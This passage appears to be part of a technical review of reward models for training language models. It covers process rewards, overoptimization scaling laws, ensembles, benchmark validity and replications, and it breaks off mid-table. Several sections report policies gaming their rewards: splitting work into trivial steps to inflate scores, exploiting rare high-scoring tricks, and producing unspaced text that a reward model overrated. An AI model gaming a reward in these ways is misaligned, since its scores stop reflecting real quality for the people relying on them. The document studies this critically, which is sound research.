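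The weight of 0.2 may be misleading in other groups too. One sample solution in the paper has a reward of 2.58, which would be impossible if neither part could exceed 1. The algorithm appears to use the process model's raw output, before it is squeezed between 0 and 1. If so, the process model contributed about 1.78 of the 2.58, more than twice as much as the check.

The team trained eight language models on 2,500 problems and averaged their scores on five mathematics tests. It claims that TDRM with 2,500 problems matches a baseline with 50,100. That baseline, an existing training recipe called SimpleRL, has results for four of the models. To see what the process model contributed, we also need the scores from training on the same 2,500 problems with the answer check alone:

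| Model | Before training | Check alone, 2,500 | SimpleRL, 50,100 | TDRM and check, 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 7.2 | 10.7 | 12.9 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 11.0 | 23.3 | 7.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 25.1 | 35.8 | 30.2 | 36.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 31.5 | 44.9 | 46.6 | 47.6 |

On the two 1.5-billion-parameter models, the check alone beats SimpleRL, so the process model doesn't explain the saving in data. SimpleRL leaves Qwen2.5-1.5B worse than before training, so it is a poor baseline for that model. On the smallest model, TDRM performs worse than SimpleRL.

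On the remaining model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, TDRM scores 2.7 points higher than the check alone. Nearly all of this difference comes from AIME24, a contest with 30 problems, of which TDRM solved 11 and the check-trained model solved 7. Both average 50.3 on the other four tests. The paper's claimed gain of up to 51.1% is also for this model, and is the increase from the untrained model's score of 31.5 to TDRM's 47.6. A different prompt template alone raised the untrained model's score to 38.4.

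Even so, all eight models scored higher with the mixed reward than with the check alone, by between 0.1 and 6.5 points. That would be unlikely if the process model contributed nothing, although the team chose the weight of 0.2 because it gave the best results on one of the eight. Six of the eight models belong to the Qwen family or derive from it, and some Qwen models improve at mathematics even under random rewards.

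No run combines the ordinary process model with the answer check, so the experiments don't show whether TD caused the improvement. The nearest comparison uses each process model as the only reward. Policies trained on the TD version averaged 35.8 over the eight models, and those trained on the ordinary version averaged 38.5. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the scores were 27.5 with the TD version and 45.6 with the ordinary one. These experiments suggest that adding a learned score to an answer check can help, but they give no good reason to train that score with TD. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication.

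### Prefix values from final answers

Gao and colleagues' Implicit Prefix-Value Reward Model (IPVRM) needs no step labels. It builds on the implicit reward from DPO, which compares the probabilities that a trained model and a reference model assign to the same text. Earlier work on implicit process models summed this reward over a complete solution, trained the total to predict whether the answer was right, and then used the individual terms as step scores. As with the robot and the cup, many ways of dividing the total among the steps fit the labels equally well.

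IPVRM trains the score of every prefix, meaning the prompt plus the first t tokens of the solution:

$$V(t) = \beta\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi_\phi(y_i\mid s_i)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_i\mid s_i)}, \qquad \bar v(t) = \frac{V(t)}{t}$$

Training pushes the average v̄ above 5 for every prefix of a correct solution and below −5 for every prefix of an incorrect one. In game terms, this is outcome regression. Gao and colleagues use TD only after training, to score a step by the change in V from its beginning to its end. Such changes sum to the last value minus the first, and *TPPO* (2026) uses this fact at the token level to measure progress over a stretch of reasoning.

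If a solution contains an early mistake but still succeeds, every prefix is labeled a success, including the one that ends with the mistake. Gao's team accepts this noise in return for a label at every token. With enough solutions the noise should average out, as it does when a chess program learns from won games that contain blunders.

The prefix training clearly improved the detection of wrong steps. The team tested it on ProcessBench, a collection of solutions with known errors, and got these F1 scores:

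| Language model | Earlier implicit process model | Q-RM | IPVRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 25.4 | 38.2 | 39.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.2 | 45.3 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 27.9 | 27.3 | 34.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0 | 37.7 | 38.3 |

Q-RM, a token-level reward model that learns from pairs of answers, does nearly as well as IPVRM on three of the four models. The gains in best-of-N were smaller. IPVRM raised average accuracy from 25.1% to 28.1% on Qwen3-0.6B, but only from 46.7% to 46.8% on Qwen3-8B, where Q-RM reached 47.3%. Giving more weight to early prefixes in training made the model better at finding wrong steps and worse at choosing finished solutions, while giving more weight to late prefixes had the opposite effect.

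With Qwen3-0.6B, IPVRM's F1 was 32.1 when the team judged each step by the total V up to that point, and 39.1 when it judged each step by the change in V. A low value after the ninth step may result from a mistake in the third, and the change in value helps locate the mistake. Both scores come from the same trained model, so this is cleaner evidence for using differences than anything in the TDRM experiments.

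The differences are much less informative for single tokens. Gao's team cut solutions off at random points, tried the five most likely next tokens, and had the policy finish each of the 2,500 resulting branches once. The correlation between a token's change in value and the correctness of the finished answer was 0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero at this sample size. A weak correlation is unsurprising, since a single token rarely decides whether a long solution succeeds.

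Training acts on the average v̄, but the formula bases credit on the total V, so a token can get positive credit even when it makes success look slightly less likely. For example, if v̄ falls from 5.0 after ten tokens to 4.8 after eleven, V still rises from 50 to 52.8. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the change in V isn't a change in probability. For the tokens that the policy wrote, they subtract the average change over all solutions to the same problem, which partly corrects this.

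They then trained policies with IPVRM and an answer check. On Qwen3-8B, the average score over five mathematics tests was 33.5 with the check alone, 36.3 with IPVRM added, and 37.7 when training also adjusted the probabilities of likely tokens that the policy had not chosen. This full method beat the check alone by 2.2 points on Qwen3-0.6B, and by 0.6 and 0.5 on the two Llama models. The team reports no repeated runs, so the Llama gains could easily be chance.

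Part of the improvement comes from rebalancing the reward model's training labels, not from prefix values. The reward model keeps learning while the policy trains, and on easy problems almost all the new solutions are labelled correct. On Llama-3.2-1B, the reward model's accuracy fell towards chance until the team rebalanced these labels. On Qwen3-0.6B, replacing the earlier implicit model with IPVRM raised the policy's score from 14.7 to 15.4, and rebalancing raised it to 16.7. The comparison doesn't include the earlier model with rebalanced labels, which might have gained just as much from rebalancing.

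### Labels that expect the policy to improve

The share of successful continuations measures how well the present policy does from a given step. After training, the policy should choose good continuations more often, so the step is worth more than that share suggests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues turn this idea into a label. From the usual objective, reward minus a penalty for departing from the original policy π₀, they derive this value for a partial solution:

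$$r(\text{prefix}) = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\left[e^{\eta r}\right] = \frac{1}{\eta}\ln\left(1-p+p\,e^{\eta}\right)$$

Here p is the original policy's chance of success from that point, and η is larger when the penalty is weaker. The second form holds when a correct answer earns 1 and an incorrect one 0. If 4 of 16 continuations succeed, p is 0.25, and the label is 0.48 with η = 2 and 0.86 with η = 10. As η approaches zero, the label approaches the soft label, 0.25, and as η grows without limit, the label approaches the hard label, 1.

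This entropy-regularized process model doesn't use TD, since every label comes from sampled continuations. It could in principle, because the value of e^{ηr} at one step equals its average over the possible next steps.

On MATH-500, with 64 solutions per problem from a Mistral model, the new labels led to 41.8% correct choices. Hard labels reached 39.8%, an outcome model 39.2% and soft labels 38.4%. The team also compared the three kinds of step label on all 5,000 problems of the full MATH test:

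| Solutions per problem | Entropy-regularized | Hard labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.9 | 33.4 | 32.8 |
| 16 | 36.2 | 36.2 | 35.0 |
| 64 | 38.6 | 37.5 | 36.7 |

With 64 solutions, the lead over hard labels shrinks from 2.0 points to 1.1, and with 4 solutions, hard labels score higher. TDRM's 2.2-point lead on MATH-500 could shrink in the same way, but TDRM reports no result on the full test. The advantage over soft labels seems more reliable.

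The best η was 1 or 2 for MATH and 15 for GSM8K, so the method has an extra number to tune for each kind of problem. The paper reports this search on the same test problems, which probably makes the method look a little better than it is.

### Do step labels beat outcome labels?

TD differences are useful only if judging steps is better than judging whole answers, and the evidence on that is mixed. In TDRM's best-of-N tests on MATH-500, the ordinary process model beat the outcome model all four times, by 1.4 to 2.2 points. But when Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested 64 solutions from a DeepSeek model on GSM8K, their outcome model scored 90.1%, ahead of the process models with hard labels (89.0%) and soft labels (88.6%). In Lightman's experiment with human labels, the process model led by 5.8 points, much more than in either of these studies. Better labels may explain the larger lead, though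 the models and problems also differed.

The TDRM team used each kind of reward model on its own in reinforcement learning. The outcome model produced the better policy for six of the eight language models, but never by more than 1.5 points. The process model did better on the two Qwen2.5-Math models, by 9.7 and 5.4 points. Training with either reward badly hurt the two smallest Qwen models, and the process model reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's average score from 11.0 to 0.0. *VeriGate* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which a trustworthy answer check is hard to cheat but doesn't assess individual steps, while a learned process reward covers every step but can be biased or gamed.

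A model can be trained to judge steps without step labels. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a model to write out its reasoning about a solution, mark each step as valid or invalid, and then predict whether the final answer is right. The reward depends only on that last prediction. The step marks improve if the model has to follow the steps to predict the outcome, but nothing prevents it from learning to predict the outcome without following them.

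Results also depend on how training uses the step judgments. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares several rewards based on the same process reward model, using average accuracy on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME contest. A reward based only on the model's final verdict reached 41.1%, and the best method that used the step judgments reached 44.0%. The worst result came from a reward that gave 40% of its weight to the share of correct steps. With this reward, the policy learned to split simple operations into many tiny steps. If one step out of five is wrong, 80% of the steps are correct. Splitting the four correct steps into nineteen raises that share to 95%, but the answer is still wrong.

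Rewarding changes in value should make this trick pointless. If a step raises the chance of success from 0.5 to 0.6, splitting it into ten smaller steps still earns 0.1 in total, and a step that adds nothing earns nothing. But if the model's value estimate rises after a step that adds nothing, the model will still reward that step.

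## Does a reward model that predicts preferences better train a better policy?

A reward model that predicts preferences better often trains a better policy, but less reliably than one might expect. Pairwise accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the reward model gives the preferred answer the higher score. A developer wants to know how good a policy's answers will be after it has trained on those scores. Accuracy may not predict this well, because training moves the policy towards answers unlike those in the pairs, and because accuracy ignores how far apart the scores are.

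### Rare errors

In one simple case, a more accurate reward model always leads to better answers on average. Suppose the true quality of the answers to a prompt follows a bell curve, and the reward model's score is the true quality plus random noise that follows an equally wide bell curve. The model then orders 75% of random pairs correctly. The highest-scoring of 16 answers will on average be 1.25 standard deviations better than a typical answer, compared with 1.77 for a perfect reward model and about 0.55 for one that orders 60% of pairs correctly. Choosing from more answers also improves the average result.

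Now suppose that one answer in 1,000 is worthless but contains a trick that earns it the top score. Only 0.2% of random pairs include such an answer, so the error hardly affects accuracy. Best-of-4 picks one of these answers 0.4% of the time, but best-of-1,000 picks one 63% of the time. Reinforcement learning can do worse, because once the policy starts producing such answers, training makes them more common.

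### Gold scores and proxy scores

Measuring this with people would require an enormous number of judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model instead. This "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, scored pairs of answers and labelled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of these labels. They then optimized a policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the policy's answers.

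The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. The team measured how far a policy had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original policy, which is the average of the log ratio in Stiennon's penalty term. With d as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fitted the gold scores well:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta\log d)$$

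Here α sets the initial gain and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the gold score would peak at 1.25 when N was about 1,400. Halving β would double the peak score.

Gao's team found these formulas by trying several on their own data, so a good fit alone would be weak evidence for them. The evidence for the best-of-N formula is much better, because they settled on it using values of N up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

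Larger proxies led to higher gold scores, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. More labels also helped, although below about 2,000 comparisons proxies of every size did little better than chance. Making four passes over the same labels instead of one did not raise the gold score, but making one pass over four times as many labels raised it substantially. A larger policy gained less from optimization because its answers were better to begin with, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

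These experiments also provide some support for judging reward models by their accuracy. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two proxies with the same loss on held-out labels hold up equally well under optimization, regardless of their size or the number of labels they were trained on. Performance on held-out pairs may therefore be a good guide to which reward model will train the better policy when the models come from the same family and learn from the same source of labels.

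Noise like that in the bell-curve example can't explain the fall in the gold score, which requires another kind of error, such as the rare trick. With such noise, the true gain is smaller than the proxy gain, but a higher proxy score still means a better answer on average.

Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applies the reinforcement-learning formula to methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's judgments in place of gold scores. The formula's typical error was half that of a simple quadratic fit. Correcting for answer length did not eliminate overoptimization and may have made it worse.

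### How much more labels help

Gao's team found no simple rule for how the gold score depends on the number of labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and recorded the highest gold score each proxy could reach with best-of-N. This peak grew roughly as √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in comparisons adds a little less than the one before. For example, √log M rises by 0.42 from 600 comparisons to 6,000, but by only 0.34 from 30,000 to 300,000.

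The rule comes from a simple argument. The best of m draws from a bell curve lies roughly √(2 log m) standard deviations above the average, and M comparisons can include at most 2M different answers. If K is the limit on KL divergence, σ the standard deviation of true quality and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

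A developer should therefore let the policy move further only as the logarithm of the number of labels grows.

The argument assumes that the quality of each answer is independent of the others, so a label gives no information about answers that weren't compared. Real reward models are useful because they generalise, and Aouad's team tested theirs on new prompts. The good fit is therefore more a finding about these models than a confirmation of the theory. The fit is also nearly as good with log M as with √log M. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation and log M explained 99.0%. The team added labels by adding prompts, so a greater variety of prompts may explain some of the gain. They did not train a policy, and only selected or reweighted answers that a fixed policy had already generated.

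### Five reward models instead of one

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, rebuilt Gao's experiment with open models and data. Their policy was a Pythia model with 1.4 billion parameters, their proxies had between 7 million and 1.3 billion, and their gold model had 7 billion. They report the same qualitative rise and fall, so the pattern doesn't depend on OpenAI's private models. Because human annotators often disagree on a quarter of pairs or more, they also flipped 25% of the gold labels in one version of the data to make the labels more realistic.

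They then tried to prevent overoptimization with an ensemble. They trained five reward models on the same labels, changing only the random starting weights of the scalar head and the order of the data. If one of the five overrates an answer by accident, the other four probably don't. The team compared three ways of combining the scores, and a small example shows how they differ:

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest score | Mean minus half the variance |
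|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1.5 from all five | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The mean favours answer A because of a single high score. The other two methods favour B.

Coste's team ran best-of-N with up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, the ensembles' final gold score was up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models when the labels were clean, and up to about 75% higher when they were noisy (the abstract gives 70%). The two cautious methods showed no overoptimization, while taking the mean still led to overoptimization when the labels were noisy. The baseline averages five single reward models, so one unlucky seed can't explain the gain.

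The reinforcement learning experiments used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common algorithm that changes the policy in small steps. The cautious methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty of 0.01 to stop it. With noisy labels and a single reward model, stopping overoptimization required a penalty of 0.2, which restricted the policy so much that the quality of its answers fell. The main comparison averages three PPO runs, and the others use one run each.

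This is good evidence that ensembles remove errors caused by chance in training. But random label flips are easy for an ensemble to handle because they don't push all five models in the same direction. If most annotators favour confident answers, all five models will learn to score those answers higher, and their agreement will look like certainty.

Language models that act as judges can make many of the same errors. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, asked several of them whether summaries were faithful to their articles. None matched the human labels more than 74% of the time. If two judges were each right 72% of the time and made independent errors, they would agree about 60% of the time, but Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 agreed on 89% of the summaries. Wrong human labels must explain part of this overlap, since the annotators agreed with each other only 73% of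 the time. Even so, adding a second judge of this kind would reveal few of the first one's mistakes. Jacob Eisenstein's team concluded in the title of a 2023 paper, cited by Aouad and colleagues, that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

### What a benchmark score predicts

Training a policy with every candidate reward model is expensive, so developers usually compare their accuracy on a benchmark first. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how much this reveals. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset with different shares of the labels flipped, and let each serve in turn as the gold model for the other nine. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used set of test pairs, with the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved:

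$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}$$

J is a policy's average gold score. π₀ is the original policy, π is the policy optimized against the proxy, and π\* is the policy optimized directly against the gold model.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Reward models with similar accuracy could still lead to quite different policies. These correlations may also overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality, because flipping labels produces reward models that differ mainly in how noisy they are, whereas real ones also differ in what they get wrong. The 90 pairings also reuse the same ten models, so they are much weaker evidence than 90 separate experiments.

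Wen's team also found that the most informative test pairs depend on how the policy is optimized. Pairs with a very good answer and a middling one were most informative for PPO, while pairs with a middling answer and a poor one were most informative for best-of-N. This makes sense because PPO moves the policy further, so the reward model has to compare better answers. Using more answers per prompt also made the test more informative, even with the same total number of labels.

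Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, asked people to judge the final policies. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts, and nine well-known reward models scored them. The team used DPO to train one copy of Llama for each reward model, with that reward model's top-scoring answer to each prompt as the chosen answer and a randomly ranked one as the rejected answer. Visitors to Chatbot Arena then cast 12,190 votes on the trained models.

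The best policy got a rating of 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original model, so it would be expected to beat the original about 55% of the time. Four of the nine policies got ratings slightly below the original's, including the one trained with the largest reward model (340 billion parameters). Those four differences are within the margin of error, but they show that training with a respected reward model may bring no visible gain.

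Of the measures Frick's team tried, accuracy on individual human votes predicted the ratings best, with a reported correlation of 0.77. A reward model's accuracy in its weakest category was more informative than its average accuracy, perhaps because a policy can exploit any weak spot. But with nine reward models, that correlation is compatible with a true value from about 0.2 to 0.95, and picking the best of many measures inflates it. The accuracy test and the ratings both used votes from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that favors the style these voters like does well on both. Several team members had helped build the Athene models, whose reward models took the top two places.

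RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. This is weaker evidence against RewardBench than it seems, because the team had chosen reward models that already scored well on it. When all the candidates score near the top, small differences between them aren't very informative, and chance can easily reverse their order.

There is much more data on RewardBench 2, the newer test that mostly offers four answers per question. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) collected 1,865 prompts for *RewardBench 2*, most of them unpublished questions from real users. They scored 113 reward models on the benchmark and had each one pick the best of 16 answers on seven other tests. The models' average scores on the benchmark and on the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87, so the benchmark is a very useful guide for best-of-N.

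With PPO, a higher reward model benchmark score led to a better policy only among the weakest reward models. Malik's team used 17 reward models to train policies from a starting model that averaged 54.1 on nine tests. In suitable training set-ups, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a model trained with DPO on the same preference data. The team reported the best checkpoint it found for each reward model, so one that caused heavy overoptimization later in training could still look good in this comparison.

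Accuracy is therefore a sensible screen, because running a benchmark takes far less compute than training a policy, and a reward model that fails the benchmark is unlikely to train a good policy. Among reward models that pass, a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one over another for reinforcement learning.

### When the scores are too close together

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (2024) reports that moderately accurate reward models, rather than the most accurate ones, produced the best language models in tests of relevance, factuality and completeness. A possible explanation, from Razin, Wang and colleagues' *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), is that reinforcement learning is slow when the gaps between scores are small, even if the scores are in the right order.

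Suppose a policy is equally likely to write either of two answers. One reward model scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.50. Both rank them correctly, but the second pushes the policy towards the better answer with only a hundredth of the force. Razin's team measure this with reward variance, the variance of the scores across answers that the policy is likely to write:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)\right] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi}\left[\left(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\right)^2\right]$$

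The time a policy needs to improve by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance of the reward model's scores on the policy's answers, raised to the power −1/3. Cutting the variance to a thousandth multiplies this minimum time by ten. Developers usually rescale reward models to a common range, which removes differences that are only a matter of units. The variance is still low after rescaling if the reward model uses most of its range on answers that the policy never writes.

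To test this, the team trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia policy with several reward models and used another reward model as the true reward. Some learned from existing answers in a public dataset, some from the policy's own answers, and some from a mixture. One artificial model ranked everything perfectly but squeezed the scores together:

| Reward model | Accuracy on existing answers | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Reward variance |
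|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on existing answers | 76.2% | 58.7% | 0.314 |
| Half of each | 75.8% | 64.0% | 0.555 |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 63.0% | 66.0% | 0.630 |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

The perfect ranker improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on existing answers. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

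The negative correlations are no cause for alarm, because they appear to come from just six reward models, and Razin and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial one affects them. The five ordinary models rank in the same order by variance as by accuracy on the policy's answers, so they can't show which of the two mattered. The artificial model does show that compressing the scores into a narrower range slows training. The table also gives a strong reason to test accuracy on the policy's own answers, since the ordinary model with the highest accuracy on existing answers had the lowest of the five on the answers it would have to score.

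High variance also has risks. In another experiment with four public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised that model's score the most, but the model was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise to match. A slow start isn't a permanent disadvantage. In the first couple of passes, training on some of the learned reward models raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did, but with longer training the true reward of their policies levelled off sooner and could fall.

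Reward variance also helps explain why accuracy predicts some outcomes better than others. The size of the gaps between rewards affects PPO, where the link with accuracy was weaker. It doesn't affect best-of-N, for which Razin's team prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. It didn't affect Frick's policies either, because the reward models only ranked answers for DPO.

A reward model can also put wide gaps between equally good answers. RewardBench 2 includes questions with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Suppose a reward model gives "red" 5, "green" 3 and a wrong answer 2.5. It ranks both right answers above the wrong one, yet a policy gains four times as much by switching from "green" to "red" as by switching from the wrong answer to "green". RewardBench 2 therefore also checks whether the gap between right and wrong answers is larger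 than the spread among the right ones. A developer could round the scores to a few levels, which would remove trivial differences between equally good answers. But if every sampled answer to a prompt rounds to the same level, the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

### A reward model that suits the policy

The same reward model can give widely different scores to one policy's answers and nearly equal scores to another's. Razin's team trained several Pythia and Llama models with the four public reward models and found that the best reward model for training varied from one policy to the next, so a single ranking of reward models can't show which is best for each policy.

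In Malik's PPO experiments, the policy's performance dropped most when the reward model and the policy had different origins. The policy was Tulu 3, which is built on Llama 3.1. Reward models built on Meta's own instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 often scored higher on the benchmark but barely improved the policy. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Performance also dropped when the reward model and the policy were trained on different kinds of prompts. The team advises developers to apply a high-scoring reward model's recipe to their own policy instead of downloading the model.

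The task matters as well. Gehrmann took a test for reward models made up of difficult pairs of translations and tried CometKiwi on it, a three-year-old program for scoring translations with only 550 million parameters. The table shows how often it and two much larger language models picked the translation that people had rated higher:

| Translation | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse 32B | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
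| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi was the best judge of translations into Chinese and the worst judge of translations into English. On the summaries, a model trained to check them also beat the general judges, with a correlation of 0.59 with human labels compared with 0.50 for the best of the others. Gehrmann trained no policies, so it is unknown whether CometKiwi would stay accurate when a policy is optimized against it. But a developer who wants a reward model for one narrow task should include the older specialised programs in the comparison, since they would never find them through a general benchmark.

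## Do the reported gains hold when others repeat the work?

Researchers can check a published result through a reproduction, a replication or a controlled comparison. A reproduction reruns the original code with the original data and models. It can expose a lucky random seed or a copying error, but it also repeats any flaw in the design. A replication rebuilds the method with new code, models or data, so it tests whether the result depends on the original set-up. A controlled comparison changes only one ingredient, such as the loss function, to isolate the cause of the result.

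Huang and colleagues replicated the summarization system that Stiennon's team had developed at OpenAI, and Coste's team replicated the overoptimization curves. Runarsson and Lucas ran a controlled comparison in Othello, and Sun and colleagues ran one between Bradley–Terry models and classifiers. TDRM seems to have had no independent check.

### The summarization system, rebuilt

Huang's team kept the original Reddit posts and human labels, but wrote new code and used Pythia, a family of open language models. They trained models of three sizes with four random seeds each. Stiennon's team had searched for a good learning rate at each stage of training, but Huang's team used one rate for every stage and size, so their results don't depend on careful tuning.

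| Reward model | Accuracy on Reddit summaries | Accuracy on news summaries | Agreement with GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 62.8% ± 0.2 | 62.7% ± 1.3 | About 40% |
| 2.8 billion | 66.9% ± 0.3 | 66.5% ± 1.0 | 72.6% |
| 6.9 billion | 68.9% ± 0.4 | 68.6% ± 0.3 | 76.7% |

The ± figures are standard deviations over the four seeds. On Reddit summaries, the gaps between model sizes are several times larger than the variation between seeds. The larger models also did better on summaries of news articles, although the reward models were trained only on Reddit posts. The largest model beat the smallest on 14 of the 16 batches of labels and lost on the other two, by 2.6 and 1.8 points.

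The last column gives the share of pairs on which the reward model and GPT-3.5 preferred the same summary. The smallest model agreed with GPT-3.5 on fewer than half the pairs, though it agreed with people 63% of the time. Huang and colleagues conclude that it had learned different preferences from GPT-3.5's.

Huang's team also used GPT-3.5 to judge the finished policies, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat the human-written references nearly 80% of the time. Stiennon's team reported 61% for their 1.3-billion-parameter model but used human judges, so the two figures aren't comparable. Huang's team therefore used GPT-3.5 to judge OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model as well, and their own two larger models did better.

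Length explains some of the win rate, because reinforcement learning made the summaries longer and GPT-3.5 chose longer summaries more often. But at every length, the policies trained with reinforcement learning beat those trained only by imitation. The replication therefore confirms that larger models and reinforcement learning help, though it doesn't show how much people would prefer the new summaries, because nobody asked people to judge them.

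### Two failed runs out of four

Two of the four policies with 1 billion parameters failed, reaching a KL divergence from the original model of about 50 and 85. Both received more reward than the successful runs, even after the KL penalty, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the reference summaries less than 20% of the time. They had learned to run whole sentences together without spaces. The reward model's training data probably contained no such text, so the model had not learned to score it low.

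If half of all runs fail, a team that trained only one policy of this size would miss the problem half the time, and a team that trained three would miss it one time in eight.

Huang and colleagues list more than 20 details of the method, several of which a reader of the original paper could easily get wrong. For example, they turned off dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. PPO compares each token's probability before and after an update, and dropout changes that probability even when the network hasn't been updated.

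The original paper's formula for the scalar head's random starting weights mistakenly leaves out a square root that appears in the code. With a hidden state of 2,048 numbers, anyone who followed the paper would start with weights about 45 times too small. Huang's team don't report whether this would have changed the results.

They tested reward whitening, which rescales the rewards in each batch to a common spread. Policies trained with it won less often, but they also wrote shorter summaries. Among summaries of similar length, whitening made little difference, so the shorter length explains most of the drop in wins.

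### Twelve thousand runs

Sun's team compared the Bradley–Terry loss with a classifier that ignores which answers were paired. They used six language models, two datasets, three ways of choosing pairs, six levels of label noise, three kinds of reward model, four amounts of data and five random seeds. Multiplying these gives 12,960 runs, but the runs are far from independent, because they cover only 12 combinations of language model and dataset in the main experiments and changing the seed doesn't add new kinds of prompts.

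The runs need little computing time because the team trained only small reward models on fixed embeddings. Together, they take about 6,000 hours on one processor core, or about two days on a machine with 128 cores. Anyone with such a machine could rerun the study, since the team promised to release the answers, labels and embeddings.

Each reward model chose the best of 500 answers to each test prompt, and a gold reward model scored the choice. In most settings, the classifiers chose better answers than the Bradley–Terry model. Their advantage shrank as the labels became more accurate, and the Bradley–Terry model chose better answers when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. The paper plots these differences without listing their values, so it is hard to say how much a developer would gain by switching to a classifier.

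Human labels probably have error rates above that 10% threshold, where classifiers do better. Judging by how often Stiennon's researchers disagreed, 16% to 27% of individual labels go against the majority. Using several annotators per pair would lower that rate, so the advice to use a classifier applies best to cheap labels with one annotator per pair.

The classifiers' advantage over the Bradley–Terry model on noisy labels is surprising because the simulated annotators followed that model exactly. They chose the better answer with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the gap in gold score and β sets how reliable they are. The way the small networks were trained may explain the result. Sun's team used one default configuration throughout, and they acknowledge that tuning would probably improve the results. Some tuning to limit the effect of noise, such as a stronger penalty on large scores, might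 help the Bradley–Terry model more than the classifiers.

Sun and colleagues also found that comparing answers to different prompts produced better reward models than comparing answers to the same prompt, but the benefit depended on how similar in quality the paired answers were. The team had the gold model rank ten answers to each prompt. When they paired the two middle answers, same-prompt comparisons often produced a useless reward model, and comparisons across prompts helped greatly. When they paired the best answer with the worst, most of the benefit disappeared. Randomly chosen pairs had about the same average gap in quality as the two middle answers, so ordinary datasets may have room for improvement. A developer could get some of that improvement by collecting more varied answers to each prompt.

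### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

Comparing the Bradley–Terry model with regression on ratings is harder because the two methods need different labels, so a difference between two published models may come from their data. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) collected both kinds of label for the same prompts and answers. Annotators first rated each answer on a five-point scale, then said which answer was better and whether it was slightly better, better or much better.

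Three to five people judged most pairs. The team averaged the three most similar judgments for each pair, then dropped pairs where those three still differed widely or averaged close to zero. This left 7,118 pairs. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.88. Much of that rise follows automatically from removing the judgments that disagreed.

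They trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with each method and tested it on RewardBench. The overall score is the average of four categories, three of which appear here:

| Training method | Overall | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 | 84.2 | 94.6 | 95.8 |
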